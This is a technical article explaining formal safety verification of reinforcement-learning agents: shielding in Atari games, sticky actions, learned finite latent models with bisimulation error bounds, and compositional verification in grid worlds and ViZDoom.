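With H set to 5, every agent satisfied all four shallow properties. Before shielding, the average share of safe traces for these properties ranged from 5 to 86 percent, according to the poster. Scores rose only marginally. The researchers think this explains why ordinary training doesn't remove the violations.

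The shield did not help with most of the difficult properties. In the full paper, an agent trained with the DQN algorithm had no safe traces for 26 of the properties, with or without the shield. For an agent trained with IQN, a newer algorithm, the number was 21.

The shield also guarantees only that the agent chooses an action with five safe steps ahead whenever one exists. The agent can still enter a dead end where the danger is six steps away. One step later, no safe sequence remains, so the shield allows any action without breaking its guarantee.

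Looking further ahead would help, but the number of possible input sequences grows exponentially. If all 18 inputs are available, there are 18^5, or about 1.9 million, sequences of five steps and about 3.6 trillion of ten. The shield rarely has to try them all, but it may have to when almost every option is bad, which is when the shield matters most.

Bowling is the clearest example of the problem. The property is to avoid missing all the pins, and according to the researchers, a shield would have to look hundreds of frames ahead to enforce it. The agent makes its mistake at the throw, but the ball rolls for so long that a five-step search doesn't detect the miss until no action can prevent it. If the miss comes 200 frames after the throw and the agent picks a new action every four frames, a common setting, an exhaustive search would have to cover 50 decisions, or about 6 × 10^62 sequences.

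Later shields look ahead in a learned model, so they don't need an emulator while the agent is running.

### What "exact" covers

The method is exact for the traces it follows, as the full paper claims, because it uses no learned model between the agent and the game and no estimated probabilities. But the result applies only to the chosen starting points and to an emulator setting that many researchers have since stopped using.

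Machado and colleagues explain that the original console had no source of random numbers, so a memorized sequence of actions can score well. The machines extracted in Freeway and Bowling scored well this way. To demonstrate the problem, the researchers tested a deliberately crude algorithm called the Brute, which repeats the best sequence found so far and occasionally tries a random change. It scored 6,909 in Asterix and 1,432 in Space Invaders, while DQN scored 3,501 and 673.

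Their remedy is sticky actions. At every frame, with probability ς, the emulator repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one:

Aₜ = the agent's new action with probability 1 − ς, and the previous action with probability ς.

With ς at 0.25, the Brute's scores fell to 308 in Asterix and 148 in Space Invaders. DQN's scores hardly changed, at 3,123 and 687. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, turns sticky actions on by default, although they usually lower scores somewhat.

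Sticky actions would make the 30 traces branch. Whenever the agent changes its action, the change may take effect at once or later, and the game may continue differently in each case. If the agent changes its action 100 times in a game, there are at least 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. The researchers followed the trace without any delays, which has a probability of 0.75^100, or about 3 in 10 trillion.

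Some branches would lead back to the same state, and a checker could merge them if the recent frames the agent uses and any history the label depends on also match. How much this would save in a real game is an open question.

If everything else about the setup stayed the same, the 229 failures would carry over to sticky actions, but the 72 passes might not. The trace without delays remains possible under sticky actions, however unlikely, so a violation in that trace still disproves the claim that the agent never does anything unsafe.

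Other ways of adding randomness vary in how difficult they make an exact check:

- **Human starts** begin the game from one of a fixed set of positions taken from a person's play. Each position still has only one trace, so the method would work unchanged and cover more varied situations than idle starts do.
- **Random frame skips** repeat each action for three, four or five frames, with equal probability. Each decision then has only three outcomes, but 20 decisions already allow about 3.5 billion combinations.
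- **Random action noise** occasionally replaces the agent's action with any legal one, so a single decision can have up to 18 outcomes.

For any of these, sampling is the practical alternative. If 300 independent games with sticky actions contained no violation, the risk of a violation per game would be below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. This is weaker than an exact result, but it describes a more realistic game.

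Whether a game runs without randomness depends on the emulator. Stella, the emulator inside the Arcade Learning Environment, fills the memory with random values at the start, using a seed based on the system clock. A researcher has to fix that seed to get the same trace twice.

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, found a subtler case in Xitari, the version of the emulator that DeepMind used for DQN. One game uses the uninitialized contents of an extra memory chip on its cartridge as a source of random numbers during its demo sequence. Xitari used the clock to fill this chip and ignored the user's seed. The game looked different on every run, but the console's main memory stayed the same, so comparing that memory alone would not have revealed the problem.

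Thirty traces also cover only a tiny part of what a game could do. If a game lasts three minutes at 60 frames per second, the traces contain 324,000 frames, while the console's memory has 2^1024 possible contents. Most of those contents could never occur in play, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but nobody knows how many could. The traces contain only those that one agent reaches from nearly the same start. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes the underlying trade-off, in which guarantees about how a policy and its environment interact over time are more informative, but the number of states quickly explodes.

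Checking the network alone avoids the explosion. In *Deep Binary Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Verification*, Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) trained Atari agents whose networks have mostly binary parameters, which makes them easier to verify, and then checked robustness properties. Such a check covers how the network reacts to its input, but it can't determine whether the agent ever gets hit, because that also depends on the game.

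### Game code rebuilt with AI

A search found no later exact safety checks of game programs, including those people rebuilt with AI in 2026. But such checks should now be easier to attempt, because readable versions of game code have become much easier to produce.

Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that decomp.dev, a site where volunteers reconstructed the source code of games, has closed. Reconstructing a medium-sized game used to take years, and the site's administrator says recent AI models have made the work far faster. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* describes a reconstruction of a 2009 shooter in which 83 percent of the functions match the original byte for byte. A proof about the source code of a matching function should carry over to the original, as long as the proof respects how the compiler translates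 the code, but the remaining 17 percent of functions lack the match this relies on.

Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console in two versions, each in a different programming language. Coding agents wrote large parts of both, and the project took about 137 hours of active work. In tests on 64 games, both versions reproduced every byte of the console's working memory and every pixel. Each test used one fixed sequence of inputs, so the results are very good evidence that the versions are equivalent, but not proof for every possible game.

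One of the two versions can run many games in parallel on a graphics card, at about 3.1 million steps per second in Pong. At that rate, searching every sequence of five steps would take less than a second, not counting the time for labels and the agent's network. Seven steps would take three and a half minutes, and ten would take two weeks. Faster emulation therefore extends the shield's range by only a few steps, which is far too few for Bowling.

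In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote the rules of more than 45 Atari games as readable code. Each game's state is a structured list of items such as positions, speeds and scores, including the random seed. Safety labels could use a car's position directly, which would remove the need for error-prone pixel labels. Symbolic methods could also work with the rules themselves and might cover many starting positions at once. This removes much of the reason Giacobbe and Kroening's group gave for treating the game as a black box.

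However, the rewritten games are not quite the same as the originals. Delfosse and colleagues aim for similar behaviour and difficulty, not a bit-for-bit match. They had AI agents compare the code with a specification, had people play both versions side by side, and compared how agents learn in each. They also warn that small differences between simulators prevent a trained agent from transferring directly. A proof that an agent never gets hit in the rewritten Freeway would therefore apply only to that program until someone showed that it also holds for the original.

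## How is a finite model with a measured error learned from experience?

When researchers can observe an environment only by acting in it, as with most robots, they have to learn the finite model from recorded experience and estimate how wrong it might be. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez built on an earlier result about latent models to develop two versions of a method that does both.

### Two losses that limit the error

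*DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) proved that two quantities bound the error in a latent model's predictions. The work was meant to help agents learn from images, not to verify those agents. An Atari frame has 33,600 pixels, but the positions and velocities of three objects are enough to play Pong, so a good embedding function would keep little else.

A DeepMDP is a latent model whose training minimizes two losses. For a state s and an action a, they are

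L_R(s, a) = |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|

L_P(s, a) = W(φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a)).

R and P are the real rewards and transition probabilities, and the versions with a bar are those of the latent model. φP is the distribution of the next latent state when the real environment takes the step and φ encodes the result. W is the Wasserstein distance, the distance in the earlier definition of the transition loss. The reward loss is the error in the predicted reward.

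The global version of each loss is its largest value over all states and actions. Nobody can measure this when large parts of the environment are hard to reach, as in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The local version averages the loss over the states and actions that a particular policy visits, so recorded play is enough to estimate it. From here on, L_R and L_P are the local losses.

For a policy that chooses actions from the latent state, Gelada and colleagues prove that

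average |Q(s, a) − Q̄(φ(s), a)| ≤ (L_R + γ K L_P) / (1 − γ).

Q is the expected discounted reward after taking action a in state s, and Q̄ is the same quantity in the latent model. K limits how much the model's values can differ between two latent states, relative to the distance between them.

The proof is short. Call the average gap Δ. The model's immediate reward is off by L_R on average. Its distribution over next latent states is off by L_P, which changes the expected future value by at most K × L_P. Even when the model predicts the right latent state, the value it assigns there may be wrong. On average this error is Δ again, because the policy's long-run distribution over states is the same one step later. The last two errors lie one step in the future, so they count for γ:

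Δ ≤ L_R + γ K L_P + γΔ.

Solving for Δ gives the bound. The argument works only if the losses come from the policy the bound is about, since another policy would have a different long-run distribution.

This was not yet enough for model checking. The latent space was continuous, so its states could not be listed and checked one by one. Gelada and colleagues proved a connection to bisimulation only for the global losses, and only speculated that local losses would allow something similar. Their experiments also treated the environment as deterministic, which reduces the Wasserstein distance to the distance between two points. On Atari, they added the two losses to the training objective of a conventional agent, and its scores improved.

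### The variational version and its failures

In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) made the latent space finite, allowed for randomness and continuous actions, and proved bisimulation bounds for the local losses. They assumed that rewards lie between −1/2 and 1/2, that the embedding function preserves labels, and that the environment is ergodic, meaning that a policy settles into the same long-run mix of states wherever it starts. Episodic tasks can meet this last condition if a new episode starts whenever one ends.

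The paper also provides a practical way to measure the transition loss. Measuring it directly would require many possible next states from the same state, but an agent acting in a continuous environment rarely returns to exactly the same state. So the estimate uses the single next state that did occur:

L̂_P = average of 1 − P̄(φ(s′) | φ(s), a),

where s′ is the next state. If the model gave the next code a probability of 0.9, the step adds 0.1 to the total before averaging. To get within ε of the long-run average with probability 1 − δ, the agent needs to play at least ln(4/δ) / (2ε²) steps. Delgrange and colleagues set ε to 0.01 and δ to 0.005, which requires about 33,400 steps. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which in its basic form assumes independent samples. Consecutive steps of one episode are not independent, so the stated confidence strictly applies only if the researchers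 draw the steps independently.

The estimate is also higher than the true loss whenever the latent model gives more than one possible next state. In the four-state game from the beginning, a perfect model has an L_P of zero. But from the clear state, the three possible successors have probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the average of 1 − P̄ is 1 − (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.34. From the threat state, it is 0.5.

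This happens even if the real environment has no randomness, because many states share a code. A slowly moving car may keep the same code for several steps, and from the code alone, a model can at best give a probability that the code will change. A high estimate can therefore reflect a bad model, a coarse but accurate one, or both. An estimate that is too high still gives a valid guarantee, but a weaker one.

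Delgrange and colleagues trained the model as a variational autoencoder, with the code as its middle layer. Training minimizes the sum of two terms, the distortion and the rate. The distortion measures how poorly the networks reconstruct states, actions and rewards, and the rate mainly measures how poorly the latent model predicts the next code. The rate uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is easier to compute than the Wasserstein distance used in the bounds. Reducing the rate doesn't necessarily reduce the losses in the bounds, so those losses must be measured after training to obtain a guarantee.

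The worst of this design's three problems was posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives every state the same code. This makes the next code perfectly predictable and brings the rate down to zero, but it also makes the code useless. The plain version of the method collapsed this way in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

To prevent the collapse, the researchers rewarded the encoder for using many codes, phased in the prediction term gradually, and replayed recorded steps more often if they had rare codes or poor reconstructions. Without this selective replay, the CartPole encoder still ended up using only two codes.

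These measures made training slow. In CartPole, the encoder first spent about 400,000 steps spreading states over the codes, to the point of choosing codes at random. The model began to learn how the environment behaves only after that.

The third problem was that the transition model predicted each bit of the next code separately. This distorted the probabilities so much that, before measuring the losses, Delgrange and colleagues replaced them with transition frequencies counted over another 200,000 steps in the environment.

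### A binary code with reserved bits

*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange et al., 2023) avoids all three problems. It keeps the binary codes, in which some bits copy the labels. In CartPole, for example, a code has nine bits. Three bits copy the labels, which show whether the cart's position is unsafe, whether the pole's angle is unsafe, and whether the episode has just ended. The encoder produces the other six, so it can distinguish at most 64 kinds of situation for each combination of labels.

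The encoder computes a real number for each bit and outputs 1 if the number is positive and 0 otherwise. During training, a smooth curve replaces this jump to provide a gradient, so a bit can have any value between 0 and 1. A setting called the temperature controls how steep the curve is. The final model uses a temperature of zero, which makes every bit exactly 0 or 1. The distance between any two different codes is then 1, so the transition loss can never exceed 1.

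### Why the bits can't be independent

The paper explains the problem with independent bits using a four-state Markov chain, which is separate from the game at the beginning. Each state's code has one bit for "goal", one for "unsafe" and one learned bit. The chain starts at 000 and moves to the goal, 100, with probability 1/2, or to one of two unsafe states, 010 and 011, with probability 1/4 each.

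A model with independent bits can get the probability of each bit right. The goal bit is 1 half the time, the unsafe bit is 1 half the time, and the learned bit is 1 a quarter of the time. But multiplying these probabilities gives the wrong distribution over whole codes:

| Next code | Meaning | True probability | With independent bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | Start | 0 | 3/16 |
| 100 | Goal | 1/2 | 3/16 |
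| 010 | Unsafe | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 011 | Unsafe, second state | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 110 or 111 | Goal and unsafe at once | 0 | 1/4 |
| 001 or 101 | No state of the chain | 0 | 1/8 |

In total, 3/8 of the probability goes to codes that don't belong to the chain, and most of that goes to codes that are both goal and unsafe. Another 3/16 goes to staying at the start, which never happens. The transition loss at the start is 9/16, although each bit has the right probability. More data wouldn't help, because this type of model cannot represent that goal and unsafe exclude each other.

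The 2023 model is autoregressive, which means that it predicts the bits in order and uses the earlier ones to predict the later ones:

P̄(b₁b₂…bₙ) = P̄(b₁) × P̄(b₂ | b₁) × … × P̄(bₙ | b₁…bₙ₋₁).

Each factor also depends on the current code and the action. In the example, the goal bit is 1 with probability 1/2. If it is 1, the other two bits are 0. If it is 0, the unsafe bit is 1, and the learned bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. These probabilities reproduce the chain exactly. The model also no longer needs a separate round of counting to correct its probabilities.

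### A policy that can run inside the model

The original policy can run alongside the latent model while the real environment supplies the full states. But a model checker works only with the codes, so it must check the latent policy instead.

When the environment has a short list of actions, the latent policy uses the same list. In LunarLander, an action is instead two real numbers between −1 and 1. The latent policy chooses among three latent actions, and another network turns the choice into those two numbers. This network also uses the code, so the same latent action can produce different engine settings in different situations.

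The latent policy learns from data that the original policy collected. Delgrange and colleagues pointed out in the variational paper that a small mistake can take the agent somewhere the original policy never went, where it has no data to learn from. One remedy is to let the latent policy choose some of the actions during data collection, starting with half of them and gradually reducing the share to zero. Of the five tasks in the 2023 paper, this remedy was used only for Pendulum.

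In the 2023 experiments by Delgrange and colleagues, the copies generally matched the original policies' scores, and some did better. The researchers suggest that merging similar states can remove erratic behaviour, because the agent then has to act the same way in all of them. Policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots, were harder to copy.

### What the training minimizes

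The training objective is

reconstruction error + L_R + β × (W_steady + L_P),

where β is a weight that the researchers choose. The reconstruction error measures how far the decoded states and actions are from the real ones. The two terms in brackets are the regularizers. Unlike the variational version, this objective contains both losses from the bounds directly.

The transition regularizer, L_P, trains the latent model to predict the next code. The steady-state regularizer, W_steady, trains the latent policy to imitate the original one by comparing two distributions of transitions. The first comes from encoding a real state and the original policy's action, then using the latent model to predict the next code. The second comes from running the latent model by itself under the latent policy. When the two distributions match, the latent policy visits the same codes and takes the same actions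 in the model as the original policy does in the real environment.

The steady-state regularizer also works against posterior collapse. Delgrange and colleagues fixed each learned bit's probability of being 1 at one half in the latent model's long-run distribution. An encoder that gave every state the same code would be far from that distribution. The researchers observed no collapse in any of the five tasks, and they didn't need the special replay or the gradual phasing-in.

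Computing a Wasserstein distance exactly takes a lot of computation, so the method uses an equivalent definition. The distance is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, among all functions whose values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between those points. A neural network can be trained to find the function that gives the largest difference, with a penalty that keeps its slope close to 1. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez call these networks discriminators in their talk slides, *Distillation of RL Policies through Bisimilar Latent Models with Formal Guarantees*, because the networks learn to distinguish what the latent model can generate from what it can't.

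The training loop works as follows:

1. Take a batch of 128 recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state.
2. Encode the states and actions.
3. For each encoded state and action, let the latent model predict a next code.
4. Let the latent model generate transitions by itself. Draw a code from its long-run distribution, an action from the latent policy, and a next code from the transition model.
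5. Update the discriminators. One compares the real next codes with the predicted ones, and the other compares the encoded play with the transitions that the model generated by itself.
6. Once every 5 to 20 rounds, depending on the task, update everything else: the encoder, the decoders, the transition and reward models, and the latent policy. The aim of this update is to reduce the reconstruction error, the reward loss and the two distances that the discriminators estimate.

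Training was up to ten times faster than with the variational version. The CartPole model that the researchers later verified came from step 120,000. At that step, the variational version would still have been spreading states over its codes.

The recorded steps come from the original policy, so training reduces the losses under that policy, but the bounds depend on the losses under the latent policy. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the objective would contain exactly the losses in the bounds if the data came from the latent policy. For the final measurement, they run the latent policy in the real environment and use the estimate from the variational paper.

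### What the two bounds guarantee

Both bounds use a bisimulation distance, written d̃, because exact bisimulation is too strict for learned models. Under a fixed policy, d̃ is the most that the value of any property from a chosen logic can differ between two states. The logic includes discounted probabilities of reaching a goal or avoiding a danger, and can include rewards. The distance is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar. It can compare a real state with a latent one if we treat the two models as parts of one larger model.

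The abstraction bound compares real states with their codes:

average d̃(s, φ(s)) ≤ (L_R + γ L_P) / (1 − γ).

The average is over the states that the latent policy visits in the real environment. Across these states, the value that the model checker computes for a state's code differs from the state's true value by at most the right-hand side on average, for any property in the logic. For properties that depend only on labels, Delgrange and colleagues show in the variational paper that the reward loss drops out, which leaves γ L_P / (1 − γ).

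An average doesn't guarantee anything close to this for a particular state. The error could be small almost everywhere and large in a rare emergency. It could also be large in the starting state, where the agent spends very little time but where a model checker's answer usually applies.

The representation bound compares two real states with the same code:

d̃(s₁, s₂) ≤ (L_R + γ L_P) / (1 − γ) × (1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂)).

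Here ξ(s) is the long-run share of time spent in s under the latent policy. The bound guarantees that the encoder hasn't merged two often-visited states that behave very differently. This matters because the latent policy must treat merged states alike, and the model checker gives them the same value.

The abstraction bound also limits how far apart two states with the same code can be. If the average distance between a state and its code is at most B, a state s that accounts for a share ξ(s) of the average is at most B/ξ(s) from its code. The distance between two states with the same code is then at most the sum of their distances to it. For a state that the agent visits in one step out of a thousand, the limit on the distance to its code is 1000B. When positions and speeds are real numbers, a single exact state normally has probability zero, so the limit becomes infinite. In such environments,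 the bound supports the general idea that small losses keep very different states from sharing a code, but it doesn't give a usable number for two particular states.

With γ at 0.99, even the abstraction bound multiplies the transition loss by 99, so only very small losses lead to an informative guarantee.

### The five verified models

Delgrange and colleagues verified one latent model for each of five standard control tasks. For each task, they chose the policy that best combined a high score with low losses. They then used value iteration to compute the discounted probability of failure from the initial state, with a discount factor γ of 0.99.

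| Task | Numbers that describe the state | Possible codes | Label bits and learned bits | Transition loss | Failure | Computed value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 4 | 512 | 3 + 6 | 0.400 | The cart's position or the pole's angle becomes unsafe during the episode | 0.0317 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 1,024 | 4 + 6 | 0.382 | The episode ends before the car reaches its goal | 0 |
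| Acrobot | 6 | 8,192 | 8 + 5 | 0.649 | The episode ends before the two-part arm swings up to its target | 0.0022 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 5 + 8 | 0.540 | The episode ends with the pendulum at an unsafe angle | 0.0348 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 16,384 | 7 + 7 | 0.131 | The episode ends without a safe landing | 0.0702 |

In all five tasks, the agent receives between two and eight numbers instead of an image. These numbers already describe the physical state, such as the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and speed, so the encoder never has to find the cart in a picture or work out its speed from several frames.

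Some codes cannot occur. In Pendulum, one label means that the pendulum is within 60 degrees of upright, and another means that it is above the horizontal. The first cannot be true without the second, so a quarter of the 8,192 codes match no real position.

The computation needed for checking rises quickly with the length of the code, as in LunarLander. The variational paper used 16 bits and five latent actions for this task, and the researchers reduced these to 14 bits and three actions to make verification more manageable. The transition model can give any code some probability of following any other, so a full table of probabilities would have had about 21 billion entries at the original size and about 800 million at the reduced size.

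The computed values are discounted, so they are not failure rates. In four of the tasks, a failure counts only when the episode ends, after many steps of discounting. An episode of Pendulum normally lasts 200 steps, and 0.99^200 is about 0.13. If every episode in the latent model also lasted 200 steps, a value of 0.0348 would mean that the agent fails in about 26 percent of them. But the latent model has no clock, so its episodes vary in length and the conversion is uncertain. The value of zero for MountainCar means that the car always reaches its goal in the latent model, to within numerical precision. Because the measured transition loss is 0.382, this doesn't prove that the car always reaches its goal in the original environment.

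The 2023 paper defines failure in LunarLander in two ways. The main text describes it as reaching an unsafe position or angle. The appendix and the slides by Delgrange and colleagues define it as ending the episode without a safe landing, which requires contact with the ground and motors that are off. For CartPole, the printed conditions label a position of 1.5 or more and an angle of 0.15 radians or more as unsafe. Read literally, they do not cover a cart or pole that goes too far in the other direction.

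The goal in MountainCar is at position 1.5 in the 2023 paper and at 0.5 in the variational one. The 1.5 is probably a misprint, since the standard track ends at 0.6. With the goal at 1.5, the car could never reach it and would fail in every episode, and the computed value would not be zero.

Delgrange and colleagues also compared the average discounted reward in the real environment with the average in the latent model. The two differed by 0.04 in LunarLander and by 2.2 to 4.3 in the other tasks. Rewards were between −1/2 and 1/2, so the discounted total could range from −50 to 50, and relative to that range the models predicted rewards fairly well. However, a model can predict the total reward well and still be wrong about a rare failure.

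The bounds do not require the original state to be a short list of numbers, and later work applied the method to images. Training is harder on images because the objective adds the error in reconstructing the state to the errors for actions and rewards, and with thousands of pixels, the state error can easily outweigh the others. Delgrange and colleagues warn that images may therefore need a different measure of distance.

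## How far has this method gone on image observations?

The method has worked in a first-person video game. In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) learned finite latent models for an eight-room map in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the game Doom. The agent receives a game frame at every step. When the map started with eight enemies, the discounted success probability they computed from the models was about 3 percent higher than the one they measured. In their other case study, a grid world, four of the five computed values were more than 20 times too high.

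Both environments consist of rooms. A reward that comes only at the end of a long journey gives an agent little to learn from, and a single latent model of the whole journey would have to be very large. The researchers therefore assume that a map of the rooms and the doors between them is available. For the inside of the rooms, the method needs only a simulator, not a description of what happens there. In a warehouse, for example, drawing the floor plan is easier than modelling every encounter between a robot and the forklifts.

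Each exit direction has its own policy, trained to leave a room by that exit without first entering a bad state (a reach-avoid property). Whenever the agent enters a room, a planner chooses an exit, and the policy for that exit controls the agent until it leaves.

### Training a policy and its model together

In the 2023 method, researchers first trained an ordinary policy and then trained a latent policy to imitate it. The new algorithm, WAE-DQN, skips the imitation. It combines the earlier auto-encoder with the DQN algorithm, which estimates the future reward of each action, and repeats these steps:

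1. Encode the current state and choose an action from the code. Usually this is an action with a high estimated value, but the agent sometimes tries others.
2. Carry out the action and save the step in a buffer, which holds up to 750,000 steps.
3. Draw 128 saved steps, and update the encoder and the latent model to reduce the auto-encoder's losses, including the transition loss.
4. Draw 64 saved steps, and update the value estimates by the DQN rule. This update may also change the encoder.
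5. From time to time, copy the current encoder and value network into a second pair that otherwise stays fixed.

The second, fixed pair keeps training stable. DQN moves each estimate towards a target, which is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The fixed pair supplies that next-state value so that the target doesn't shift whenever the codes change their meaning.

Training both parts together also suits verification, because the latent policy, whose losses determine the error bounds, now collects the data itself.

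According to the appendix by Delgrange and colleagues, the ViZDoom training departed from the standard procedure by having the agent explore with the smooth version of the codes, which made training easier. The researchers switched to exact bits for verification, so the computed values describe how the policy acts on exact bits. It may have acted a little differently during exploration.

The second change was to stop reconstructing the input from the code, which keeps pixel errors from dominating the training objective. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, which depends on the labels and the transition loss, not on reconstruction. The code may leave out something the policy needs, but that would show up as poor play.

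### From room values to a plan

The value of a room, for a given entrance and exit, is the discounted probability that the agent leaves by that exit without first entering a bad state. Value iteration on the latent model gives these values, and the planner uses them in a much smaller MDP. Each state of this MDP is a doorway paired with the direction the agent passes through it, except for one state that represents failure. The actions are the exits. After the planner chooses an exit, the agent reaches the next doorway with a probability equal to the value of the room, and otherwise fails.

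Treating a discounted value as a probability works because discounts multiply. If the agent takes three steps to cross one room and three to cross the next, the total discount is γ³ × γ³ = γ⁶, the same as for any six-step journey. The researchers prove that, if the room values are exact, the small MDP gives the same result as a model containing every state of every room.

If the agent can reach the goal through one room with a value of 0.4 or through two rooms with a value of 0.7 each, the planner chooses the two rooms, because 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The planner also has to store which door the agent came in by, because an exit that is safe from one side of a room may lead past an adversary from the other. The researchers prove that it needs no other memory.

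Discounting also makes the planner trade safety against speed. With γ at 0.99, a room that the agent always crosses safely in 100 steps has a value of 0.37. A room where it dies half the time and otherwise crosses in 20 steps has a value of 0.41, so the planner would choose the more dangerous room. Someone who cares mainly about safety would want γ closer to 1, but this weakens the error bounds.

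In the biggest grid world, the planner has at most 169 states, while a full model would have about 1.4 million. This world has 49 rooms in a seven-by-seven layout, with at most 84 doors between them. The planner needs two states for each door and one for failure. A full model would have to combine each of the 8,192 codes per room with the current room and the chosen exit.

All rooms with a similar layout also use the same codes, so the method trains only four latent models, one for each exit direction. Training separate models for nine rooms would require up to 36. No model in the grid world has more than 8,192 states, however large the map becomes.

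### What the plan assumes about entering a room

When the agent passes through a doorway, the model draws the agent's starting state in the next room from a distribution that depends only on the doorway. The researchers call this distribution the entrance function. It covers, for example, where the adversaries in that room might be.

In both case studies, the agent's situation on entering a room also depends on what happened earlier, because its health or remaining lives carry over and adversaries can move from room to room. Suppose a room has a value of 0.9 for a healthy agent and 0.5 for a wounded one. If half of the recorded arrivals are wounded, the room's estimated value is 0.7. If the planner's route is more dangerous and four in five arrive wounded, the correct value is 0.58.

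This kind of mismatch can arise because the researchers must learn the entrance function before they have a planner. They ran the room policies in random order, recorded how the agent entered each room, and trained a network on 25,600 examples. Like the transition model, the network predicts the bits of a code one at a time. The entrance loss, L_I, is the average distance between the learned distribution and the true one under the final planner.

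Their theorem bounds the error for the whole journey:

|V − V̄| ≤ (L_I + K × average L_P) / (ξ_reset × (1 − γ)).

V is the true discounted probability of success from the start, and V̄ is the computed one. The average covers the rooms and exits the planner uses. ξ_reset is the share of steps at which the environment resets, so 1/ξ_reset is the average episode length.

This bound applies to the start of the game, unlike the averages in the 2023 bounds, but it includes an extra factor for the length of an episode. For a single room, the bound is L_P / (ξ_reset × (1 − γ)). The number of samples needed to estimate it depends on the estimates themselves, so the proposed procedure keeps sampling until it has enough.

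K accounts for the difference between training and use. In training, each room was a separate environment, and the agent started at a random entrance. Under the planner, it enters where the previous policy took it and may spend its time in different parts of the room than it did in training. The theorem requires training to have covered every state the agent visits under the planner.

The appendix gives an upper limit on the main factor in K when the possible entry states are the same in training and in use. The limit is the largest ratio between the probabilities of entering in a given state in training and in use, raised to the power of the number of states. If the probabilities differ by 1 percent and there are 1,000 states, the limit is about 21,000. The true factor could be small, but the formula can't be used to show that for an environment as large as Doom.

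The published tables give the transition losses but not the entrance loss, which is also needed to calculate the bound for a whole map.

### The grid world and the Doom map

The grid world has rooms of 20 by 20 cells. The agent must reach a goal before it runs out of lives, and it loses a life whenever it touches an adversary or runs out of time. Some adversaries follow the walls, some chase the agent and others move at random. Power-ups make the agent briefly invincible. With nine rooms and 11 adversaries, the adversaries alone can be in about 3 × 10^31 arrangements, ignoring walls.

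The network receives one bitmap for each kind of item, marking the cells that contain it, and counters for time, power-ups and lives. This is an easy kind of image because the network doesn't have to recognize or locate an adversary.

For comparison, the researchers also trained an ordinary DQN agent on the whole nine-room map. It learned to touch adversaries less often but struggled to reach the goal, even with three lives and a time limit five times longer than WAE-DQN had in its training rooms.

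In ViZDoom, the network has to find the enemies in the picture. The map has eight different rooms. Enemies pursue and attack the agent, and new ones appear about every 60 steps. The agent can shoot, but loses reward if it misses. The property is again that the agent reaches a distant goal without failing first.

The true losses are at most 0.01 above the estimates in the table below, with 95 percent confidence for each direction. About 15,000 independent samples are enough for this bound. The estimates come from the same one-step method as before, so they may be well above the true losses.

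| | Grid world | ViZDoom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network input | Bitmaps, plus counters for time, power-ups and lives | One frame of 60 by 45 pixels, plus velocity, viewing angle and health |
| Bits per code | 13 | 14 |
| Possible codes per model | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Transition loss, right exit | 0.504 | 0.320 |
| Transition loss, left exit | 0.778 | 0.449 |
| Transition loss, upper exit | 0.496 | 0.379 |
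| Transition loss, lower exit | 0.481 | 0.481 |

By these nominal counts, the models for ViZDoom are no larger than the 2023 model for LunarLander, where the agent received only eight numbers. The researchers tried codes of 12 to 15 bits, so the model sizes partly reflect the range they searched.

The next table compares the computed values with results from play, using a γ of 0.99. The success rate is the undiscounted share of games in which the agent reached the goal. Only the two discounted values should agree.

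| Environment | Rooms | Lives | Adversaries at the start | Success rate | Computed discounted value | Measured discounted value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid world | 9 | 1 | 11 | 0.547 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid world | 9 | 3 | 11 | 0.700 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid world | 25 | 3 | 23 | 0.493 | 0.176 | 0.0078 |
| Grid world | 25 | 5 | 23 | 0.567 | 0.346 | 0.0083 |
| Grid world | 49 | 7 | 47 | 0.027 | 0.0042 | 0.0000056 |
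| ViZDoom | 8 | – | 8 | 0.893 | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| ViZDoom | 8 | – | 14 | 0.780 | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| ViZDoom | 8 | – | 20 | 0.393 | 0.087 | 0.069 |

The first version of the work, from 2024, included only the grid world. The final version reports the same grid-world results, including the transition losses of 0.48 to 0.78 and the prediction of 0.434 against a measured 0.010.

According to the paper, each measurement averages 30 games. Apart from rounding, all the success rates are multiples of 1/150, so each rate probably comes from five batches of 30. If so, the agent won only four of its 150 games in the 49-room grid.

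### Why the predictions failed in the grid world

Delgrange and colleagues call the grid-world predictions consistent with the observations because each lies between the measured discounted value and the success rate. This is a very weak test, since with nine rooms and three lives, any prediction between 0.01 and 0.70 would have passed. The prediction is a discounted value, so it should be compared with the measured discounted value, and it is 43 times too high.

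The latent models seem to badly underestimate how long the agent takes to win. With three lives, the agent won 70 percent of its games, but the discounted value was only 0.010, which is consistent with each win taking about 420 steps. The predicted value of 0.434 would require the agent to win in about 83 steps, even if it won every game.

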